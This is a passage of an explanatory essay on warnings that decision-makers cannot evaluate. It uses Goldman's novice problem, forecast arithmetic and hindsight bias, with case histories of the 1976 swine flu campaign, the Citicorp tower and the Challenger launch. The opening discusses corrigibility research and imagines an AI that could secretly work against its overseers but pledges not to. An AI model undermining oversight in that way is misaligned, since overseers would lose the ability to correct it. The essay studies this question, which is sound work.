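# Technical warnings that decision-makers could not evaluate, from Challenger to advanced AI

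## What it means to be unable to evaluate a warning

A warning is a claim, by someone with relevant knowledge, that a planned or continuing course of action risks serious harm. The decision-maker, the person or body with authority to act on the warning, often knows less about the subject than the person who gives it, as when managers rely on engineers or ministers on epidemiologists. This usually works because the decision-maker can follow enough of the argument to evaluate the warning, which means judging how likely it is to be true from its content and not only from who gives it. Sometimes the decision-maker cannot do this. The losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes all came after specialists had raised concerns. Other warnings led to expensive precautions against dangers that may never have existed.

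Advanced AI could make the problem much harder. Suppose an environmental agency plans to release an engineered microbe that breaks down plastic in rivers. Its AI system, which is far more capable in microbiology than anyone on staff, reports that the release will destroy fisheries downstream. The agency's scientists find no error in the AI's four hundred pages of reasons, but they cannot follow the central argument. The AI adds that it will carry out the release if they tell it to, without stalling or secretly working against them, so the choice rests entirely with people who cannot tell whether the warning is sound.

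Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, and defers to its overseers (the people or bodies responsible for directing and correcting it) when they disagree with it. Deference is the important part for warnings. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues (2015) applied the word to an AI that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, such as pressing a shutdown button. They found that no design they examined met all their conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates those conditions, including that the AI must not stop humans from pressing the button and that any further AI it creates must also be corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* applies the term to goals, which are corrigible if they allow changes that people request through designated channels.

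*SIGMA* (2026) includes a model specification, a written statement of how an AI should behave. Under it, the AI should not undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because flawed training may have given it mistaken beliefs or bad values without its knowing. The agency's scientists face the same doubt about the four hundred pages, which may reflect a better grasp of river ecology or a fault in training. They have no obvious way to tell which. Whether developers should build AI this way is a separate question, on which *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further and proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal.

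People have long experience of a milder version of the agency's position. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, contrasts a bounded gap in capability with a radical one. A central bank knows more about money than the legislature that set it up, yet legislators can still monitor the bank, assess its performance and take back its powers. If an AI far outstrips its overseers, Rost argues, this relation risks reversing, because the AI understands them much better than they understand it. The human disasters all involve bounded gaps, since the decision-makers could in principle have learned the engineering or asked other engineers. They are therefore an imperfect guide to the AI case, though probably the nearest one with known outcomes. If people went wrong across a small gap, a larger one looks worse, unless the AI also turns out to be much better at explaining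 itself than the engineers were.

### Four ways a warning can fail

Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism official, and R.P. Eddy wrote a book about people whose accurate warnings nobody heeded. As The Washington Times (2017) described their method, it consists of questions about four components: the warning, the decision-makers, the person making the prediction and the critics who reject it. That is a list of the parties and what passed between them. To find out what went wrong, it helps more to follow the warning along its route, which can break at four points. An engineer who finds water seeping through an earth dam might run into any of them:

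- Transmission fails. The engineer's memo stops with a supervisor, and the director who could lower the reservoir never sees it.
- Understanding fails. The director reads that the dam shows signs of "piping", an engineer's word for water eroding a channel through soil, and sends the memo to maintenance as a plumbing job.
- Judgment fails. The director knows that the engineer is predicting a collapse and concludes, wrongly on the evidence available that day, that the chance is negligible.
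- Other aims win. The director accepts that the dam may well collapse and keeps the reservoir full anyway, because the town needs the water in August.

People often say "they ignored the warning" whether the warning never reached the decision-makers, they could not evaluate it, or they believed it but put other aims first. The remedies for these cases have little in common. A hotline to the director of a dam can help an engineer's warning arrive, but it does not help a director who cannot evaluate the warning. A better explanation does not help when the director already believes the engineer but cares more about supplying water in August. Putting other aims first is not always a mistake, since every dam carries some risk and towns need water.

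Real cases need to be sorted with care. A director who badly wants the reservoir full has a motive to find the memo unconvincing, so it can be hard, even for the director, to tell poor judgment from competing aims. After a disaster, those in charge also have a motive to say that nobody told them. Each case from 1976 onward falls under one or more of the four headings, though in some, investigators dispute which heading applies. The agency with the microbe has a problem of understanding and judgment, not transmission.

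### Goldman's novice and two experts

When one specialist warns that a plan is dangerous, another usually says it is fine. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked what a novice can reasonably do when experts disagree. The novice has no opinion worth relying on and lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before having to choose. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the two experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

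A novice can rarely accept an expert's conclusion on the grounds that the premises are true and support it, because experts' arguments consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements. These belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice may still infer that one expert knows more than another if the first has a rebuttal for every point the second makes and the second leaves objections standing, even without being able to assess any of the rebuttals. Clarke relies on a similar sign. According to MIT News, he told an audience that people with a legitimate warning hand their data to other experts and invite them to prove it wrong. But a confident crank can issue the same invitation, and Goldman concedes that quick, smooth answers may show only that a witness was well coached.

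The question decision-makers tend to ask, according to Clarke, is who else believes it. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when the answer should count. Let D stand for "the plan is dangerous", and suppose expert X already believes D. Hearing that expert Y believes it as well should multiply the odds of D by

P(Y believes D, given that X does and D is true) ÷ P(Y believes D, given that X does and D is false).

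If Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds no evidence, because Y would agree whether X was right or wrong. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right. Y's agreement is evidence only to the extent that Y would have caught an error X missed, for example by running a separate experiment or checking X's reasons for flaws. Ten engineers who all trust one colleague's calculation provide no more evidence than the colleague alone, and a hundred copies of an AI model may provide no more than one copy. Credentials have a similar weakness, because they record the agreement of whoever awarded them.

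An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot, because the other experts a novice might consult share it too.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day will know. A statement that only experts could evaluate becomes one that anyone can check, and a novice who sees someone get such things right again and again can infer real expertise without sharing it. But Goldman notes that novices can only occasionally get hold of these records. A juror, for example,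 cannot research the rival witnesses.

This method works poorly for warnings of disaster because disasters are rare, and hardly any engineer has a history of predicted dam collapses to inspect. When a decision-maker heeds a warning and stops the plan, often nobody learns whether the harm would have occurred. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people may rely on an authority for its results without following its reasons, but only where they can still judge the results for themselves. Rost raises the related difficulty that people may be unable to do this with a far more capable AI. Goldman's whole list also has a problem, since a novice may need some of the expertise they lack to tell a real rebuttal from a fluent evasion, or an independent expert from a follower.

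### When a warning justifies action

A decision-maker who cannot judge a warning's content must still decide whether to act on it. The standard rule for this decision comes from the study of weather forecasts. If p is the probability of harm, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of preventing it, the rule is to act when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. For example, if canceling a plan costs 2% of what the disaster would cost, the decision-maker should cancel whenever the probability of disaster is above 2%. The rule assumes that acting removes the danger entirely.

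What a warning does is change p, and the size of the change depends on two properties of its source. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, defines them as forecasters do. The hit rate is the share of truly dangerous cases in which the source warns. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it warns. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them with the prior, which is the probability of danger before anyone spoke:

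p after a warning = (prior × hit rate) ÷ (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 plans are dangerous, and two sources each warn about 90% of the dangerous ones. One source also warns about 10% of the safe plans, and the other about 50%.

| | 10% false-alarm rate | 50% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about dangerous plans | 90 | 90 |
| Warnings about safe plans | 990 | 4,950 |
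| Probability of danger after a warning | 90 ÷ 1,080, about 8.3% | 90 ÷ 5,040, about 1.8% |
| Cost of acting on every warning, at 2% of a disaster each | 21.6 disasters | 100.8 disasters |
| Cost of ignoring every warning | 90 disasters | 90 disasters |

If action costs 2% of the loss, the decision-maker should act on a warning from the source with the 10% false-alarm rate but not on one from the source with the 50% rate, even though the two warnings may be worded identically. Eleven of every twelve warnings from the better source concern a safe plan, yet obeying all of them is still far cheaper than ignoring them. A decision-maker who stops listening after a few false alarms may therefore be discarding a good source.

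By Stephenson's general condition, following a source beats ignoring it only if its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate exceeds (C ÷ (L − C)) × ((1 − prior) ÷ prior). In the example, the required ratio is about 2, so a source with a 90% hit rate is worth following up to a false-alarm rate of roughly 45%. If only one plan in a thousand is dangerous, the required ratio rises to about 20, and the tolerable false-alarm rate for the same source falls below 5%. The value of a warning therefore depends more on a low false-alarm rate when disasters are rarer.

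The condition minimizes average losses, which suits someone who faces many such decisions and can absorb the bad outcomes. Stephenson finds that someone trying to avoid a very large total loss is better served by a source that warns more readily. In a worked example with 30 forecasts, a hazard that strikes one time in 30 and protection costing a tenth of the loss, the best false-alarm rate is 8% for minimizing average losses and 23% for limiting extreme ones. However, frequent false alarms can also make listeners less likely to comply. Roulston and Smith (2004) modeled this effect in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* and found that forecasters can then do better by setting the warning threshold above C/L. They prefer forecasters to state probabilities, because a bare "do not proceed" contains a hidden assumption about what the listener stands to lose.

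People do not apply this arithmetic well unaided. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports a laboratory game in which 207 people were given money and could pay $5 to protect it from a possible $20 loss. Players said how much they would pay for a warning signal with known error rates. They offered too much for poor signals and too little for good ones, and when the danger was rare they made too little allowance for false alarms. The pattern was most consistent with people lumping false alarms and misses together as "errors".

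Outside a laboratory, decision-makers rarely know the rates and also have to guess the prior. The arithmetic still shows the disadvantage of being unable to evaluate a warning. Decision-makers who can follow the arguments can separate a source's sound warnings from its unsound ones, which in effect lowers its false-alarm rate. Without that ability, they have to judge each warning by the source's average reliability.

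### Hindsight and selection

Ignoring the source that warns about half of all safe plans is the right policy in the earlier example, yet about one in 56 of the ignored warnings is true. An inquiry into the resulting disaster will find a memo that predicted it and a manager who set the memo aside, and the manager will look negligent.

Psychologists call part of this effect hindsight bias. Once people know that something happened, they believe it was more predictable than it was. In experiments Fischhoff reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), people who learned an outcome judged it to have been more likely beforehand, and the knowledge also changed which facts seemed relevant to them. They were largely unaware of the shift, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told. Roese and Vohs, in *Hindsight Bias* (2012), give the example of a patient who sues a physician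 for missing a tumor on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has seen a later X-ray with an unmistakable growth, testifies that the first physician should have spotted the tumor.

The evidence for hindsight bias is broad, but attempts to replicate the original 1975 experiment have had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is moderate at most. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 people, found an effect of 0.60, and the two most recent failed. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), telling people about the bias does not seem to cure it, but helping them reconstruct how things looked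 at the time might. For accident histories, that means relying on what the decision-maker had read and heard before the outcome, and treating later testimony about what was obvious with suspicion. Roese and Vohs add that hindsight is fine for planning the next launch or treatment but misleads people when they use it to judge the last decision.

Selection also distorts the record by affecting which cases people hear about. A crash leads to a commission, hearings and the publication of internal memos, but when a warning is false and nothing happens, there is usually nothing to investigate. *Book review* (2018), a blogger's assessment of Clarke and Eddy's book, criticizes the book for devoting only small portions to how to tell valuable warnings from those that should be ignored. The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of case studies on early warnings had the same problem, since it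 covered only warnings that went unheeded. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm and accepted only four: the 1976 US swine flu campaign, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to involve real risks, and in another third the science remained unsettled. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but this depends heavily on their definition, which counted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. They therefore excluded the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator acted on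 it, although it was plainly a false alarm for anyone deciding whom to believe. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the study labeled highly uncertain risks "real" where nobody had shown any harm. Even with better criteria, four out of 88 would not be a false-alarm rate, because calculating one would require a count of all safe activities, including those that never worried anyone, and nobody has made that count.

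## 1976 to 1978: swine flu and the Citicorp tower, two warnings that were obeyed

The American swine flu campaign of 1976, one of the four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner accepted, left an unusually full record. Joseph Califano took over the federal health department in January 1977 and within two weeks had to decide whether to release leftover vaccine. He later wrote that he knew so little that "it was difficult even to determine the questions to ask". He asked Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out how the previous administration had made its decisions. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed those decisions from official files and interviews with as many participants as they could reach.

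### How a possibility became a program

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. One recruit refused hospitalization, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12 the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified a swine flu virus in four of the men, including the one who died. Scientists blamed a related virus for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to have antibodies. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it could evidently pass from person to person. But investigators found no other outbreak in New Jersey, at other Army camps or abroad.

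The CDC's director, David Sencer, met his outside advisers on March 10. They could not show that a pandemic was coming, and nobody could show that it wasn't. In effect they put the burden of proof (the rule for who must prove their case when the evidence is inconclusive) on anyone who wanted to do nothing. The claim then grew stronger as it moved up the government:

- March 10: Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They keep the numbers to themselves, because they regard them as personal judgment and not science.
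- March 13: Sencer writes a nine-page memo that cites a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recalls the deaths of 1918.
- March 15: The health secretary, David Mathews, asks for the probability and hears that it is "unknown". He informs the budget director of projections that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".
- March 24: President Gerald Ford announces "a very real possibility" of an epidemic and asks Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

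Mathews reasoned that an "unknown" probability had to be more than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the odds had seemed too low to act on. He also failed to separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. If each chance were 2% and the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in 2,500.

Ford did try to test the advice. He had no science adviser, so he asked to hear from leading experts in person. His aides invited Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines and disliked each other, reasoning that Salk would find any flaw in a plan that Sabin supported. By Goldman's test, agreement from such a rival would be real evidence. But Salk had his own reason to approve the program, which he saw as a chance to close what he called the "immunity gap" in the population.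 Sencer had also phoned another expert the night before to tell him when to speak.

At the meeting Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and heard none, then waited in the Oval Office in case anyone preferred to raise doubts privately. One expert later regretted having kept quiet. Ford did not hear from the CDC employees who were telling CBS News that mass vaccination was unjustified. His budget examiners suspected that the CDC had exaggerated its case, but they had poor relations with the agency's technical staff and questioned the cost estimates instead. Most of this was a failure to pass on information, since neither the advisers' odds nor the dissent reached the president.

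### Stockpiling or vaccinating

Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, had asked at the March 10 meeting what point in the preparations, and in the progress of the disease, would lead the government to stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered his question or invited him to the White House. He was worried partly because he thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million people.

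Neustadt and Fineberg base much of their diagnosis on that unanswered question. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and had to order them within about two weeks, so the decision to make vaccine was urgent. The decision to inject it could wait, but Sencer's memo combined the two into a single "go or no go". Nobody had decided in advance what evidence would change the plan, so months without a new outbreak gave Ford no clear reason to reconsider, and his health officials could always truthfully tell him that a pandemic remained possible.

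They also blame specialists' overconfidence in theories based on little evidence. One prominent virologist had predicted pandemics every eleven years from three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968. A review of the previous 250 years found gaps of 10 to 49 years between definite pandemics. They advise future officials to ask experts for probabilities, since two experts who give different numbers have to explain why. If the experts refuse, officials should ask Alexander's question and get an answer before committing themselves.

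Sencer had a serious argument against waiting. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, the CDC expected mass vaccination to take two or three months, and air travel could spread a pandemic strain across the country in less than two months. A stockpile might therefore have stayed in refrigerators until it was too late. By June Sabin had changed sides and proposed training local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two. One state health commissioner claimed that his state could have finished in six weeks. Most of the advisers still sided with Sencer, but Neustadt and Fineberg found the CDC's timing estimates questionable. Its planners assumed, for instance, that emergency clinics would close one day a week.

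Vaccination began on October 1 and reached more than 40 million people in eleven weeks. No pandemic came. Doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early estimates suggested that vaccination multiplied the risk of the syndrome by eleven, to about one in 105,000, and that the risk of death was about one in two million. The government suspended the program on December 16 and never resumed mass vaccination.

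Ford told Neustadt and Fineberg that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution", and rough arithmetic supports his decision to begin vaccinating. At the estimated rates, 40 million vaccinations would cause about 380 cases of the syndrome and 20 deaths. The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans, or about one person in 3,500 of the 1976 population. A fully effective vaccine would save more lives than it took if the chance of a similar pandemic was above roughly one in 560. Even if a stockpile could have saved half of those lives, the threshold would rise only to one in 280, still far below the advisers' lowest guess of 2%.

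This calculation is too favorable to the program because it leaves out the money spent, the survivors' paralysis, the other health work the campaign displaced and the vaccine's imperfections. In March, nobody knew how common the side effect would be, and the 2% was also a guess. By October, seven months had passed without an outbreak, and the government had no stated probability to revise. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that "all-out action was a mistake" without clearer evidence of danger, though they accept that it made sense to start manufacturing vaccine at the first hint. Their conclusion is more convincing about the injections in October than about the preparations in March.

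### The engineer who reported himself

Two years later, William LeMessurier warned a bank about the new skyscraper he had engineered for it. He had set the 59-story Citicorp Center in Manhattan on four tall columns at the middle of its sides, not at the corners, to leave room for a church below. Large diagonal steel braces carried the force of the wind. New York's building code explicitly required calculations only for wind blowing straight at a face. According to Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, a student's question in June 1978 led LeMessurier to check diagonal winds, and he found that they put 40% more strain on half of the braces. He had also recently learned that the steel contractor had joined the braces with bolts instead of the stronger welds in his design.

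The bolts made the extra strain much more serious. Wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, so the bolts need to resist only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 4 and the weight presses with a force of 3, the bolts carry 1. When the wind's pull rises by 40%, to 5.6, the bolts carry 2.6, an increase of 160%. LeMessurier calculated the same increase for the tower. He also found that his New York colleagues had classified the braces in a way that exempted the joints from a standard safety margin.

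LeMessurier took his figures to Alan Davenport, a wind expert whose laboratory had tested a model of the tower, and learned that vibration could make the stresses even higher. He then calculated that a storm strong enough to break the weakest joint and bring down the building would occur about once every 16 years. The tower had a damper, a 410-ton block of concrete that reduced its swaying, and with it running, such a storm would occur once every 55 years. But the damper needed electricity, which a storm might cut off.

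By LeMessurier's account, the insurers' lawyers met him to find out whether he was "nutty". They pressed him for the wind speed that would topple the building, but he would tell them only how often a dangerous storm was likely. So they called in another structural engineer, Leslie Robertson, who said that if LeMessurier was right, they had a very serious problem. John Reed, the Citicorp executive who first heard the warning, had an engineering background and listened for half an hour. The chairman, Walter Wriston, offered his support the same day. City officials heard LeMessurier for more than an hour, asked a few technical questions and praised his candor.

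Citicorp's executives had good reasons to act without mastering the engineering. LeMessurier expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace, so his warning was strong evidence that he believed what he said, although he could still have miscalculated. The repair was also cheap compared with the possible loss of the building and of lives. LeMessurier first estimated that it would cost $1 million, and later estimates of the actual cost ranged from $4.3 million to more than $8 million. The building had cost $175 million, so even $8 million was less than 5% of its price.

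Someone without the warner's expertise could quickly check part of the warning, or order the check. Workmen opened a wall and exposed a bolted joint, though the engineers mainly wanted to see whether they could repair it. Nobody could check the claim about diagonal winds this way.

From August to October, welders worked through the night to cover more than 200 joints with two-inch-thick steel plates. Robertson hired weather forecasters. The police, the Red Cross and the mayor's emergency office planned an evacuation. Hurricane Ella approached on September 1, before the work was finished, but then turned out to sea.

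### The ethics of keeping it secret

Citicorp announced that its engineers "have assured us that there is no danger" and attributed the welding to new data on wind. LeMessurier had suggested this explanation, which had a little truth to it because the wind laboratory had slightly raised its estimates of likely wind speeds. A newspaper strike then kept reporters away, and the public didn't learn the full story until Morgenstern published it in 1995.

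Engineering courses came to use the case as a standard example of good conduct. The architecture professor Eugene Kremer disputes that reputation in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, objecting that people in the 156 city blocks covered by the evacuation plan would have learned of the danger only if a hurricane was approaching. LeMessurier defended the "white lies" as a way to avoid spreading terror. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers later considered a very similar scenario. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate concern, but found that this did not justify withholding critical information from thousands of people in danger over a long period.

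Secrecy also prevented other engineers from testing the warning. LeMessurier lectured widely on the case but released neither his internal report nor the wind-tunnel results, according to an Engineers Ireland article. The historian Michael Greenburg eventually found the main file among LeMessurier's papers at Harvard, according to *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of Greenburg's book in the trade magazine ENR. The recollection of Robert McNamara, who managed the project at LeMessurier's firm, might have prompted earlier doubts. He told Kremer that LeMessurier had studied diagonal winds at the start and concluded that they did not govern the design.

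### Was the tower in danger?

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have since reached the same conclusion about diagonal winds. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side Base* (2019), Park, Duthinh and colleagues used wind-tunnel pressures measured at 400 points on a model of a square tower to calculate the effects on a structure like Citicorp's. Diagonal winds put 20% to 30% less load on the braces and legs than winds blowing straight at a face, whereas LeMessurier had calculated 40% more strain on some braces. However, the team had neither complete blueprints nor the original wind-tunnel data, and its model stood in open terrain without Manhattan's other buildings.

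One member of the team later obtained the 1975 wind-tunnel results. Duthinh, in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, notes that the original tests included the surrounding buildings and, by LeMessurier's own account, also found that face winds did more to tip the tower over. He thinks LeMessurier treated a diagonal wind as two full face winds pushing steadily on adjacent sides. Adding them doubles the force in some braces and cancels it in others. Real wind fluctuates, and the forces in the two directions do not peak together. Computers in 1978 could not track the stress in every brace from moment to moment, but modern ones can. Duthinh concludes that designers need not consider the combined loads that alarmed LeMessurier. His account is partly guesswork, since a doubling does not match the 40% increase that Morgenstern reported.

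The reanalysis therefore contradicts the main reason for the alarm, but it does not show that the original tower was safe. Park and colleagues sized the steel in their model to meet modern standards, so they compared wind directions and did not test whether the real bolts were strong enough. The missing safety margin in the joints is a separate problem, and Duthinh calls the doubled stresses the major reason for the repairs but not the only one. He also cites a current US standard under which designers combine simultaneous wind loads at 75% of their separate values. If both loads stress a brace equally, the combined force is still one and a half times that of a single face wind, so his case depends on the moment-by-moment analysis.

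Davenport, who had the original data, made LeMessurier more worried. Duthinh finds this surprising because Davenport had developed methods for handling random wind loads. LeMessurier probably overestimated the danger from diagonal winds, perhaps by a lot. No one yet knows how large a storm the unrepaired joints could have survived.

### Why a good outcome proves little

LeMessurier told his students that the most wonderful part of his story was that "when I did it nothing bad happened". The repaired tower is still standing, but it almost certainly would be whether his warning was true or false, so by Goldman's formula its survival does not change the odds that the warning was true. Hurricane Ella did not test the warning because it missed the city. Even if the tower had not been repaired, it might have taken decades to find out whether he was right, because a building with a one-in-16 chance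 of collapse each year has about a 52% chance of lasting ten years.

The swine flu outcome is more informative. The campaign reached only about a fifth of Americans, and no pandemic appeared in other countries either, so vaccination cannot explain why the virus failed to spread. People who expected a pandemic were wrong, but those who gave it a 10% chance may have been right, since events with a 10% chance should not happen nine times out of ten. Judging how well the CDC's advisers estimated such odds would require many of their forecasts, and they recorded none in March 1976.

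## January 1986: the Challenger O-ring warning

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in freezing weather. They believed that cold would slow the response of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, but they could not give the odds of a failure. NASA managers disputed their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice that night. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. All seven people aboard died.

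President Ronald Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, to investigate. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter of the commission's 1986 report, called the decision to launch "flawed". The commission found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the joint's recent problems or Thiokol's original advice, and it thought they would very probably have waited if they had. The participants gave their own explanations at hearings, including the commission's closed session of February 14 and its public hearing of February 25.

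### How the joint sealed

Each booster was a steel tube that crews assembled from segments at the launch site. Where two segments met, a lip on one fitted into a slot on the other, and steel pins held them together. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick and 12 feet across, sat in grooves to keep burning gas from escaping. The primary ring was nearer the gas and the secondary ring was its backup. Putty shielded both from the heat. The joint was supposed to seal in four steps:

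1. Before launch, technicians pumped gas between the rings to check for leaks. This pushed the secondary ring toward its sealing position but pushed the primary ring to the wrong side of its groove.
2. At ignition, hot gas could find a hole in the putty and press on the primary ring. The ring then had to cross its groove, a distance of 20 or 30 thousandths of an inch, and squeeze into the thin gap between the steel parts.
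3. Pressure inside the booster rose to nearly 1,000 pounds per square inch in about 600 milliseconds. The steel wall bulged, which bent the joint and widened the gap by roughly 42 thousandths of an inch.
4. If a ring had already squeezed into the gap, the pressure held it there. If it had not, hot gas kept flowing past and eroding it while the gap grew.

Roger Boisjoly, a leading seal expert at Thiokol, described the joint's behavior at ignition as a race between sealing and erosion. In August 1985 his colleagues had shown NASA headquarters a chart that divided it into three periods. In the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, the joint had hardly opened, so the secondary ring would probably seal if the primary failed. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds, that became less likely. From 330 to 600 milliseconds, the engineers saw a high probability that the secondary ring would not work at all.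 At a closed session of the commission, a member pointed out that black smoke began coming out of Challenger's booster at 445 milliseconds.

Cold made the O-rings less likely to seal the joint in time. As the temperature fell from 70°F to 10°F, the rubber's hardness rose from 77 to 96 on a standard scale. The grease around the rings also thickened in the cold. Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with cold rubber to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge".

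Thiokol had also tested how fast a ring sprang back. Its engineers compressed a ring by 40 thousandths of an inch and drew the metal away at two inches per minute. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it took several seconds to recover, and at lower temperatures it took much longer. Ignition was over in less than a second, so even in mild weather a ring could not spring back fast enough to fill the widening gap. Gas pressure had to force it into place while the gap was still small. A stiff ring would take longer to move, but nobody had measured how much longer.

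### The teleconference

NASA had planned to launch Challenger on January 27 but postponed the launch because of high winds. At about 1 p.m., a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, asked a Thiokol colleague whether the cold weather forecast for the next morning worried the company. The question soon reached Boisjoly and other engineers in Utah, who were alarmed. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, told the engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature. He wanted them, not the program managers, to make this decision.

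At 8:45 p.m., 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. They had about 14 charts, some handwritten, that Thiokol had just faxed. The forecast for launch time was 26°F, and the engineers calculated that the O-rings would be at about 29°F. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F. Boisjoly had inspected those boosters after the flight and found that soot had blown past the primary ring in two joints, blackening the grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees.

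Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F. This was the bottom of the joint's validated range, the temperatures at which its expected performance had been compared with real flights. The engineers did not claim the seals would fail at 52°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, said he could not recommend a launch against their advice.

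Someone on the line objected that an October 1985 flight had also had soot behind the primary ring, although its rings had been at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more soot, and blacker soot. When people asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He had been trying since October to get better measurements of how the rings sprang back.

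George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that he was appalled by the recommendation. He added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, gave several reasons for disagreeing:

- The flight data did not show that cold caused the leaks.
- Even if cold made the primary ring useless, gas would press the secondary ring into place before the joint opened.
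- NASA had launched 24 times under rules that set no minimum temperature for the joint, and Thiokol was in effect proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch.

Mulloy also remarked that with a 53°F limit NASA might have to wait until April to launch. He later told the commission that he had been questioning the logic of the limit, and that he thought only the people in the room with him had heard the remark.

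At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol's people in Utah went off the line for about half an hour. Their discussion brought out a test result that had not been clear before. Staff had cut 125 thousandths of an inch out of O-rings and found they still sealed. On the cold flight of January 1985, hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 38 thousandths, about a third as much. Arnold Thompson, another engineer who opposed the launch, walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint for them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers.

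Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers for a vote.

Kilminster read out their reasons at about 11 p.m. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald usually answered for Thiokol at the launch site but refused to sign, so Kilminster signed and faxed it. McDonald told the NASA managers with him that he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry.

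### Who had to prove what

Everyone agreed that the evidence was inconclusive. Thiokol treated this uncertainty as a reason to wait at nine o'clock, but as compatible with launching two hours later. In the fax, Kilminster conceded that the cold rings would be harder and slower to seal and that more gas might get past the primary ring, but he called the temperature data "not conclusive" and recommended launch.

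The participants had reversed the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its hardware was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail and found none. He said he did not recognize the reversal until several days later. McDonald had noticed the same thing. At the public hearing he said that in ordinary reviews Marshall's staff had "hassled" him over very minor defects, which he thought was right.

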